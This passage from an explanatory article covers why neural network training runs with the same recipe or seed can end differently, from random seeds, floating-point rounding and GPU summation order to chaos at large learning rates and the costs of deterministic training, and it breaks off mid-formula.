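# Why learning systems that start the same can end differently, and what can still be predicted

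## What it means to predict a learning system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer program gives the weights starting values, usually random ones, and then adjusts them step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, from starting weights to finished network. Although a computer follows fixed rules, two training runs of the same network on the same data usually produce different finished networks, and occasionally one works and the other does not.

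Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, further trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with roughly 355 million weights, to detect false answers to questions. They repeated the training 59 times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's pseudo-random choices. Most of the finished networks scored about 0.97 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5, but twelve fell below 0.70, several of them close to guessing. The scores cluster around two separate values, and hardly any run landed near the mean of 0.884, which lies between them. The seed also determined which 2,000 examples each run drew from a larger pool, so the data were not quite the same, but Choi and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some runs failed even though every run used the same training set.

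### Training as one rule applied again and again

Training needs a measure of error. This measure, the loss, is a single number that the program computes from the network's outputs, for instance the squared difference between each output and the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The outputs depend on the weights, so the loss does too, and one can picture it as a landscape with a height for every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent is a way of walking downhill in that landscape. At each step the program works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves each weight a little the other way. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the step as

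θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the complete list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, until training stops. The sequence of weights is the run's trajectory. Most programs compute the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step, so the rule varies a little from step to step. But a pseudo-random number generator chooses the batches, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of batches. If the seed counts as part of the start, nothing in this description is random.

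At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a training step leaves the weights unchanged. Some minima also draw in nearby trajectories. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, where trajectories settle, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the starting weights are random, the chance of ending at an attractor is the chance of starting in its basin. Chemnitz and colleagues show that for an isolated minimum this chance is above zero exactly when the basin has some volume. Large networks have more weights than the examples can determine, so the best settings form a continuous surface. The chance of landing on a given point of that surface is generally zero, so predictions have to be about regions of it.

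### Three grades of identical start

Two runs have the *same recipe* if they share the architecture (the layout of the network), the data and the settings. They have the *same seed* if they also share the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. They are *bit-for-bit identical* if the machine also does the same arithmetic in the same order.

Two runs with the same seed may not be bit-for-bit identical, because graphics processors may add up long lists of numbers in a varying order, and the order affects how the computer rounds the result. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used programming library for neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, and warns that a central processor and a graphics processor may give different results even with identical seeds. The library's deterministic mode,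 which is often slower, replaces operations of variable order with fixed ones where it can and stops with an error where it cannot.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares two ways of training a classifier for unsafe prompts, using 437 records of runs. Training did not repeat bit for bit, even with a fixed seed. Deterministic mode fixed this and added no overhead at that scale, but it sent training along a different trajectory from the first steps. The main experiment used the default mode, so rerunning it would reproduce the distribution of results but not the exact numbers. With stricter settings, *eTracer* (2026), on a method for tracing text to its supporting evidence, reports identical losses at every step and identical final weights from repeated runs on matching hardware. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training code that works even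 for a large language model, with minimal loss of speed.

If an engineer keeps everything the same, down to the order in which the computer adds numbers, the same start gives the same network. The 59 detectors came out differently because their starts differed. That leaves open why modest differences at the start led to such different results, and whether anyone could have predicted which runs would fail.

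### When different weights make the same network

Some care is also due in deciding whether two endings differ. Between its input and its output a network has hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a fixed curve σ and sends the result on with a further weight. A network with one layer of hidden units thus computes a sum with one term per unit:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + …

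*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that units can be reordered without changing the network's function, using only the fact that the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. For example, a network with two units might compute f(x) = 3σ(2x) − σ(5x). Its weights, with the two incoming ones listed first, are (2, 5, 3, −1). Swapping the units changes the list to (5, 2, −1, 3), which is a different point in weight space, about 7 away from the first, but f(x) is the same for every x.

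This is permutation symmetry, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey along with several related symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, for example, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the orderings of separate layers multiply. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product, n₁! × n₂! × …, as the minimum number of equivalent arrangements in a plain layered network, and credits the result to work of 1990 and 1993. Two hidden layers of ten units each already give about 13 trillion. Two training runs can therefore end at distant weights and still produce the same function, so distance between weights is poor evidence that the networks behave differently.

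### Two valleys

The smallest example in which one can follow all this by hand has a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, builds a whole series of models on it. The loss is zero at w = +1 and at w = −1 and has a hump at w = 0, so the landscape consists of two valleys with a ridge between them. Its gradient is w(w² − 1), and a step of gradient descent is

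w → w + ηw(1 − w²).

Set the learning rate to 0.1, and start one run at +0.001 and another at −0.001.

| Step | w, from +0.001 | w, from −0.001 | Loss of either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.250 |
| 24 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.250 |
| 48 | 0.097 | −0.097 | 0.245 |
| 60 | 0.293 | −0.293 | 0.209 |
| 70 | 0.633 | −0.633 | 0.090 |
| 80 | 0.919 | −0.919 | 0.006 |
| 90 | 0.990 | −0.990 | 0.0001 |

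While w is tiny, w² is negligible, so each step multiplies w by about 1.1. Multiplying 1.1 by itself 70 times gives about 790, so a run that starts 0.001 from the ridge takes about 70 steps to move far from it. For the first 48 steps the loss falls by less than 2 per cent, and someone watching only the loss would think nothing was happening. They could not tell the two runs apart later either, because the loss depends on w² and is the same for both throughout. Near the bottom of a valley, each step reduces the remaining distance to about 0.8 of what it was, so the same rule that drove the runs apart now keeps each of them in place.

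A start ten times closer to the ridge delays the descent by about 24 steps and leads to the same valley. Something similar may happen in real networks. *Eddeep* (2026), a paper on correcting distortions in brain scans, reports six runs with different seeds. In most of them, the loss stayed at its initial value for 4 to 12 passes through the data before dropping abruptly, and in one it stayed there for 47. *Eddeep* suggests, as a hypothesis, that the network started near a neutral setting. All six runs then reached almost the same loss, with a relative spread of 0.44 per cent. The seed therefore had a large effect on when the loss dropped and very little on its final value, though six runs are a small sample.

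In the two-valley example, the attractors are +1 and −1, and the sign of the starting point determines which basin a run is in, as long as the start is not too far from 0. Hofmann calculates that the first step jumps over the ridge once w² exceeds 1 + 1/η, which at this learning rate means a start beyond about 3.3. A run that starts at +4 jumps to −2 and settles at −1, while one that starts at +4.5 jumps twice and settles at +1. Beyond about 4.6, the jumps grow without limit and the run reaches neither valley. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but random noise has zero probability of landing on exactly that point.

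Whether it matters which valley a run ends in depends on whether the two endings behave differently. Hofmann derives this loss by simplifying a chain of weights, in this case two equal ones. The chain multiplies its input by w twice and should return the input unchanged. On that reading, +1 and −1 give the same function, and the two endings differ only as two networks do when their hidden units are in a different order. If the sign of w also affected how the network handled some new kind of input, the difference would matter, but the training loss would not show it.

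Suppose a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but knows the start only as random noise, spread evenly to both sides of zero. Because the two valleys mirror each other, the forecast has to be 50/50, and further study of the rule will not improve it. If the forecaster learns the sign of a small start, the outcome is certain. Partial knowledge gives a forecast in between. For example, if the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.001, the start is positive about 84 per cent of the time, and so is the outcome. Each uncertain forecast is a prediction in distribution, which means it predicts how often each outcome occurs over many runs, not which outcome a single run will have. A 50/50 forecast of this kind can still be wrong, as it would be if 80 runs in 100 ended at +1.

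Choi and colleagues make forecasts of this kind for real networks, treating each run as one draw from its recipe. From the 12 failures in 59 runs, they conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 28.6 per cent of runs of that recipe fall below the bar. Such a forecast requires many runs. At the same confidence, five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 37 per cent, and it takes 22 to bring that bound below 10 per cent. The forecast also applies only to the recipe tested. BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights, failed in none of 59 runs when they trained it on 500 examples of the question-answering task, but in 20 of 29 when they used the same procedure on dialogue data.

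### Three questions about prediction

Calling a learning system unpredictable can mean that its starting state does not determine its outcome, that nobody can know the starting state well enough, or that no method finds the outcome faster than running the system. The two-valley example shows how these meanings differ.

In that case the start fixes the outcome, since the rule contains no chance. In a real training run, whether it does depends on what the start includes. A recipe does not fix the finished network, and a seed may not either if the order of the arithmetic can vary. A complete specification, down to the bit, does fix it, but knowing that this specification exists does not help a forecaster who has no access to it.

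How precisely one has to know the start varies from system to system. Near the ridge, knowing the sign of the starting value is enough, though a measurement with an error of 0.01 can't determine the sign of 0.001. In chaotic systems, small differences keep growing exponentially, so longer forecasts always need more precision. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives the standard relation, in which the time over which a forecast holds grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If differences kept growing by a factor of 1.1 per step, a measurement ten times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 24 steps. In the two-valley system the growth stops, so a precise enough measurement can predict which valley the system ends in, however long it runs. A computer also stores its starting weights exactly, and anyone with access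 can copy them, which nobody can do with a brain.

Even perfect knowledge of the start may be of little use if the only way to get the answer is to carry out the whole training run, because the forecast then comes no sooner than the result. In the two-valley example, the sign of the starting point gives the answer without running the 90 steps. Gonzalez finds another kind of shortcut for systems in which disturbances die out. Many processors working in parallel can compute T steps of such a system in a time that grows only as the square of log T, whereas for chaotic systems the same methods converge too slowly to be worth using. His result covers only one family of methods, so chaotic systems may still have other shortcuts. For example, Hofmann's one-weight map is chaotic at a learning rate of 2, yet an exact formula gives the weight after any number of steps if the start is known to enough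 decimal places.

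## Where differences between seemingly identical runs come from

The difference between the two starts was easy to see in the two-valley example, but this is harder in real training. The difference can come from random choices built into the program or from the way the hardware rounds sums.

### Random choices that a seed controls

Programs draw the starting weights at random because identical units would otherwise tend to stay identical. If two hidden units in a layer begin with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient, and the layer computes only what a smaller layer could. Random starting weights make the units differ, and each seed produces a different set of weights.

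The order of the data determines which examples share a batch, and therefore which gradient each training step follows. The program usually reshuffles the examples before every pass through the data, so two runs can use every example equally often and still take different steps.

Many training recipes add randomness in two more ways. Data augmentation randomly alters each example, for instance by cropping a picture or flipping it left to right, so that the network trains on more varied data. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any single unit.

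Some training recipes lack one or more of these sources, which makes it easier to trace a difference to its cause. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained a speech recogniser built on a language model with about two billion weights, using six seeds and starting every run from byte-identical released weights. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the six runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points.

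In this training recipe, the seed affected only data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues therefore retrained four of the seeds without dropout, and 78 per cent of the spread remained in their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. Data order probably caused the remaining spread, but they had not forced the graphics processor to add numbers in a fixed order, so they could not rule out variation in the arithmetic.

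### Why the order of addition matters

A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can store lie 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results would be 1. Such errors are common, though usually far smaller. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a program that adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Shuffling the numbers 10,000 times produced 102 different sums, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

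A graphics processor adds up a long list by giving each of its cores part of the list and then combining the partial sums. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, which can change from run to run. Programmers can avoid this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order, which slows most operations only slightly. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor gives the same result to the last bit. Computing gradients for attention, the part of the network that relates the words of a text to one another, is the only common operation in large language models that becomes much slower without the shared total.

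Whether parallel hardware introduces variation therefore depends on which routines a program uses. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes a case where it did. A small two-layer network was trained 1,000 times with the same random numbers, for ten passes through the data each time, and ended with 1,000 different sets of weights. The effect can extend beyond the last digits. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which studies language models whose weights take only two values, reports that reruns with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 in loss. In some launches, the order of addition could determine whether training stalled.

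Moving to another machine brings further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that some machines compute a × b + c by rounding once at the end, while others round after the multiplication as well. Apple's graphics processors also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different graphics processors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared lists of random integers that PyTorch generated from one seed on five processor models. Lists of up to 40,960 numbers were identical on all five, but when the length was 40,961, an older model produced a different list.

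### Varying one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source contributes by varying one at a time. To study the starting weights, they trained 100 networks, each with a different seed for the weights, while holding the other seeds constant and running the graphics library in its deterministic mode. They did the same for data order and augmentation. Arithmetic has no seed, so to study it they held all the seeds constant and ran the library in its default mode.

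The network was a 14-layer image classifier. It was trained for 500 passes through the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and it classified about 90 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Each row of the table summarises 100 runs.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | Test pictures on which two runs disagreed |
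|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Arithmetic in the graphics library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources had contributed independently, their variances would have added, and varying all four would have given a standard deviation of about 0.47. The measured value was 0.26, hardly more than for any source alone.

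For the last row, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed it to the next number the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept everything else the same. Accuracy varied between runs about four fifths as much as when all the sources varied together, and pairs of runs disagreed on nearly as many pictures.

They also compared one such network with its unaltered twin during training. Their accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first pass, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. At the end of training, the two networks scored 90.12 and 90.0 per cent. The rows of the table are similar because each source changes the weights at least a little, and training amplifies even the smallest change to about the same final size.

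Changing one bit of the starting weights of a linear classifier, which has no hidden units, changed none of its test predictions, but with a single hidden layer the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 percentage points. Randomness can also cause differences when it enters later in training. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for 50 passes through the data and only then let one source of randomness vary, the final results differed nearly as much as when it varied from the start.

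Results were much the same for a small language model with three layers of 512 units, where the random choices included a form of dropout. Over 100 runs per condition, changing one bit produced as much spread as varying all the random choices. An 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, gave similar results in 20 runs per condition. Recognising handwritten digits was a partial exception, because two runs gave different answers on 0.56 per cent of the test images when all the random choices varied, but on only 0.30 per cent when one bit was changed.

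*Randomness In Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the effects of the random choices in a training recipe with those of noise from hardware and software, usually with ten runs per condition. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network and five runs per condition, two runs disagreed on 14.89 per cent of the test pictures when only the random choices varied, and on 14.68 per cent when only the hardware and software noise did. In most of the networks, however, this noise contributed less than the random choices. With so few runs, the paper's standard deviations are much rougher than those of Summers and Dinneen.

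Zhuang and colleagues also used Google's TPUs, processors designed to do their arithmetic in a fixed order. With the seeds fixed, every run on the TPUs gave the same accuracy. Shuffling the data still had an effect, even when they put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into a single batch. In exact arithmetic, the order within a batch doesn't matter, because the gradient is an average over the same pictures. But shuffling changed the order in which the processor added the pictures' contributions, and the ten trained networks made different predictions.

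Researchers disagree on whether the starting weights matter more than the other sources. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, cite one study that found a larger effect from starting weights than from batch order and another that found the opposite. After training seven additional language models, Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, concluded that the starting weights mattered quite a lot and randomness during training very little. But seven runs are too few to measure a spread precisely, and Summers and Dinneen's 100 runs per source are better evidence. The ranking may still depend on the network and on the measure. Fixing one source, even the starting weights, can leave most of the variation in place, and this matters more for prediction than the ranking does.

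### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Rounding also affects finished models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers. Even so, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

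Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums. When the server is busier, it may therefore round the numbers for the same prompt differently. An identical set of requests would produce identical output, but users can't control what others send. The lab rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because parallel cores finish in a varying order, since computing the next token normally involves no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first.

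Changes in the last digits usually have no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then differ because each token depends on those before it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

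The remedy was to rewrite the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual routines, 55 with the new ones, and 42 with the new ones and a better attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead of their version at about 34 per cent.

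vLLM, a similar program, now offers such routines as an option. According to the manual page vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, they also make output repeatable at a temperature of 0.7, if the user supplies a seed.

### What exact repetition costs

A fixed order of addition can slow training down, because cores may have to wait for one another and the program has fewer fast routines to choose from. Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of about 15 per cent with the graphics library they used. Zhuang and colleagues found that the slowdown varied widely with the network and the hardware. Among ten widely used image networks, the deterministic mode took between 101 and 211 per cent of the normal processor time. In a six-layer network with large image filters, it took 746 per cent on an older graphics processor and 196 per cent on a newer one. They call the 746 per cent "overhead" in their abstract,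 but in their measurements it is the total time relative to the default, so the run took about seven and a half times as long.

Newer software has reduced the slowdown from deterministic training for some large models, including *DeepSeek-V4*. *DASH* (2026) addresses the gradient computation for attention, where adding numbers in a fixed order can reduce the amount of work done per second by up to 37.9 per cent. Scheduling the additions so that cores spend less time waiting made this computation up to 1.28 times faster. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

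Smaller research projects often settle for less than exact reproducibility. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026), for instance, fixes its seeds and reports results from three seeds per condition, but does not claim that individual runs repeat bit for bit. For a study that compares methods, this can be the better use of computing time, since repeating one run exactly gives no information about how much results vary between seeds.

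When language models are trained by reinforcement learning, exact arithmetic may improve the training itself. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually generate the answers with one program and compute the training steps with another. These two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, but the basic training method assumes the probabilities are equal.

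Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs of a model with about 8 billion weights. The reward collapsed partway through the run that had no correction for the mismatch. It did not collapse in the run with a correction term, or in the run where both programs gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a similar comparison with a model of 1.7 billion weights. The version with exact agreement reached a higher reward over 100 steps but ran 2.4 times slower. Both comparisons are suggestive, but the first had only one run per setting, so it can't separate the effect of exact agreement from ordinary variation between runs.

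### When every operation is fixed

Donaghy and colleagues went beyond the usual deterministic mode and tried to make the training of a language model with 1.61 billion weights repeatable across different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which slows it somewhat, and always rounds a × b + c in the same way. To match the Apple processors, it replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero on every machine. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how many cores share the work. The order of the training data also does not depend on the number of machines.

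Repeating the whole run on one ordinary computer would take too long. Donaghy and colleagues therefore published the data, the code and the state of the model after every 100 steps, so that different people can each recompute part of the run and compare the results bit for bit. If every part leads exactly from one saved state to the next, the parts together reproduce the whole run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes the difficulty of repeating large models' runs exactly as a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

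Smaller experiments have repeated whole runs. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared five fully deterministic runs of a program that learns by trial and error and found identical learning curves. When only the graphics processor's arithmetic could vary, small errors accumulated and the runs drifted apart. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that classifiers trained on a central processor with all random choices fixed agreed on every prediction, but on a graphics processor their weights diverged within 100 steps.

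Barring hardware faults, a digital run repeats exactly if every bit and every operation is fixed. The result may still be far from typical for its training recipe, and changing a single starting bit may be enough to produce a different result.

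## How small differences grow during training

Changing one bit of one starting weight can lead to a different finished network. How far ahead anyone can forecast a run depends on whether such a difference grows by a constant amount or a constant factor at each step.

### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two runs follow the same rule from starting points a tiny distance d(0) apart, and their distance after t steps is roughly

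d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt).

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If it is negative, they converge. For a rule with one weight, w → f(w), each step multiplies a small difference by the slope of f at the current weight, so the exponent is the long-run average of ln |f′(w)|. With many weights, the rate depends on the direction of the difference. As *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains, almost any difference has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates, so the largest exponent determines how fast trajectories separate.

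A deterministic system is chaotic if tiny initial differences grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds. By this definition, the two-valley example is not chaotic at a learning rate of 0.1. Near the ridge, each step multiplies differences by 1.1, but the run soon moves to the bottom of a valley, where each step multiplies them by 0.8. The long-run exponent is therefore ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

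Yet someone who measured only the first 48 steps would find a positive exponent. Real training runs also end after a limited number of steps, so any exponent measured on them is a finite-time exponent and may describe a passing phase.

### Two valleys at a large learning rate

With the learning rate raised from 0.1 to 2, the step w → w + ηw(1 − w²) becomes w → 3w − 2w³. Setting x = √2·w simplifies this to

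x → 3x − x³.

Now write x as 2 sin θ. Because sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³θ, the right-hand side equals 2 sin 3θ, and the whole rule reduces to

θ → 3θ.

Each step triples the angle and any error in it. An error in x grows faster at some points than at others, but its average growth rate is the same as for an error in the angle, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows two runs whose starting weights differ by one millionth.

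| Step | w, from 0.5 | w, from 0.500001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500000 | 0.500001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | −0.2147 | −0.2144 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 1.169 | 1.165 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.049 |
| 12 | −0.354 | 0.209 | 0.564 |
| 13 | −0.974 | 0.609 | 1.583 |

By step 12, the runs are on opposite sides of the ridge. Starting with a smaller error delays this only a little. The error triples at each step, and 3³⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, grows to fill the whole range after about 34 steps. Each further correct digit in the starting value adds about two steps to the forecast, so forecasting 1,000 steps would take almost 480 correct digits.

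Each step stretches the interval from −2 to 2, which separates neighbouring points, and folds it back onto itself, so the differences between them stay bounded. As x goes from −2 to 2, the value of 3x − x³ falls from 2 to −2, rises back to 2 and falls to −2 again, so the folded interval has three layers.

The long run is nevertheless easy to forecast. Repeated tripling spreads the angles evenly, so for almost every start the fraction of time that x spends near each value follows the density

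1/(π√(4 − x²)).

This density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards both ends. A third of the time, w is within about 0.71 of the ridge, and another third of the time it is more than 1.22 away from it. The average loss over a long run is exactly 1/8, half the height of the ridge. We can calculate this average even when we can't predict which valley the run will be in at step 50.

At this learning rate, however, the run never settles, so it would not count as successful training. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the same loss to show how chaos sets in as the learning rate rises. Below 1, a run that starts near the ridge settles in a valley. Just above 1, the run can no longer settle at the bottom and ends up alternating between two values, which are about 0.81 and 1.12 at a rate of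 1.1. At higher rates, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length until the run no longer repeats, although some narrow ranges of learning rates still produce regular behaviour. This example does not show whether networks that do learn behave the same way.

### First signs in very small networks

In 1990, Kolen and Pollack published the first report of such sensitivity in training, *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*. They trained networks with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, for a total of nine weights. One task was exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1. They counted a run as successful if the output was on the correct side of 0.5 for all four input combinations. When they drew the starting weights from ranges between ±2 and ±4, the share of runs that still failed after 50,000 passes through the data varied from 5 to 50 per cent.

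To find which starting weights led to failure, they varied two of the nine weights over a grid, held the other seven constant and trained a network from each of the 40,000 grid points. Plots of the results showed intricate boundaries between fast, slow and failed runs. For a simpler task, in which the output should be 1 if either input is 1, they zoomed in until neighbouring starts were only 0.000016 apart. They sorted the trained networks into 37 groups by the signs of their weights and found that nearly identical starts could end in different groups.

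Kolen and Pollack acknowledged that their sorting was rough. They stopped some runs after 200 passes, before the runs had converged, so part of the variety may come from unfinished training. The exclusive-or pictures used high learning rates, between 2.75 and 3.5. They did not claim that training is chaotic, since systems without chaos can also have intricate boundaries between basins. They thought the finding did not matter to engineers who only want a solution, because a good set of weights can be copied.

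### The edge of stability

The learning rate at which steps become unstable depends on how curved the loss is. In the simplest valley, ½sw², the curvature is s everywhere and the gradient is sw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If ηs is between 1 and 2, each step crosses the bottom but lands closer to it. If ηs is greater than 2, each step lands farther away, and the jumps grow. With many weights, the direction of greatest curvature becomes unstable first, and the curvature in that direction is called the sharpness of the loss. As *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains, the jumps in a valley of this shape therefore grow when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the two-valley loss, the sharpness at the bottom is 2, so the limit is a learning rate of 1, where the alternation begins.

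*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* credits Cohen and colleagues with discovering in 2021 that the sharpness of large networks often exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, without training becoming unstable. Training might be expected to fail above this limit. In full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, a state called the edge of stability. According to the paper, the sharpness rises only if it would settle above its starting level and the learning rate allows it to increase.

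A network can stay at this edge because a real loss is not exactly quadratic, so the jumps need not grow without limit. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that in two-layer networks without curved activation functions, an alternation between two states appears gradually once the learning rate passes the threshold, much as in the two-valley example. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a laptop processor. Several of its largest curvatures were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, but the curvature along the steps it took equalled 2/η, and training did not diverge. This was a small experiment by one researcher, but it illustrates that high sharpness alone does not prove that training is unstable, let alone chaotic.

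### Large steps and the choice of minimum

Liang and Montúfar (2025) prove in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent can be chaotic even when it reaches a minimum. They study matrix factorisation, the problem of finding two matrices whose product is a given matrix. In the smallest case, gradient descent looks for two numbers u and v whose product is a target y, using the loss ½(uv − y)². If y is 1 and u and v start equal, they stay equal, and each follows the two-valley rule.

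For almost every start, gradient descent reaches a minimum if the learning rate is below a critical value and fails if it is above. The critical value is the smaller of 1/|y| and

8 / (s + √(s² − 16y(uv − y))), where s = u² + v².

For example, with y = 1, u = 3 and v = 1, the limit is about 0.44. If the two numbers start equal and the learning rate is 0.1, the largest starting value that works is about 4.6 by the same formula, as in the two-valley example.

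The chaos appears at the boundary between starts that succeed and starts that fail. Every pair with uv = y is a minimum, and these minima differ in sharpness. Liang and Montúfar prove that any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains starts that lead to minima of every possible sharpness up to 2/η. In the example with a limit of 0.44, that range runs from 2 to about 4.6. Each part of the range is reached from a set of starts with positive volume, so these outcomes have nonzero probability.

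They also show that the number of distinguishable trajectories over N steps grows at least as fast as 3ᴺ, the growth rate of the two-valley map at a learning rate of 2. Stretching and folding in three layers again causes this growth. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the boundary itself fractal, with fine detail at every scale.

The theorem is exact but limited in scope. For general matrices, the proof holds only from certain special starts, including the commonly used identity matrix. All the minima give the same product, so without the penalty, the unpredictable choice of minimum affects the weights and the sharpness but not the function. The chaos also occurs only near the boundary. Liang and Montúfar prove that with the penalty added, if the learning rate is less than half of a value that guarantees convergence, gradient descent from almost every start goes to the nearest minimum.

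Liang and Montúfar tested whether anything similar happens in a real network. They trained a three-layer network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, using the same starting weights and 5,000 full-batch steps each time and varying only the learning rate, η. Over a range of moderately large rates, the final sharpness followed a smooth, predictable curve close to 2/η, so a network can train at the edge of stability for thousands of steps without being chaotic. At still larger rates, a slight change in the learning rate could move the final sharpness to almost any value below 2/η.

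### Nudging a copy of the network

These results concern unusually large steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for ordinary settings in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which measures how training responds to a single small change. In their spawn-and-perturb experiment, they train a network for a chosen number of steps, copy it and add a small amount of noise to the weights of one copy. They then train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the added noise, the copies finish identical, so any final difference must come from that noise. Frankle and colleagues had earlier split networks in a similar way, but their copies received different random batches after the split, so the experiment could not separate the effect of one disturbance from that of continuing noise.

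To compare the finished copies, Kwok and colleagues draw a straight line between the two lists of weights and compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced points along it. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on this line above the level interpolated from its two ends:

barrier = largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′), for α between 0 and 1,

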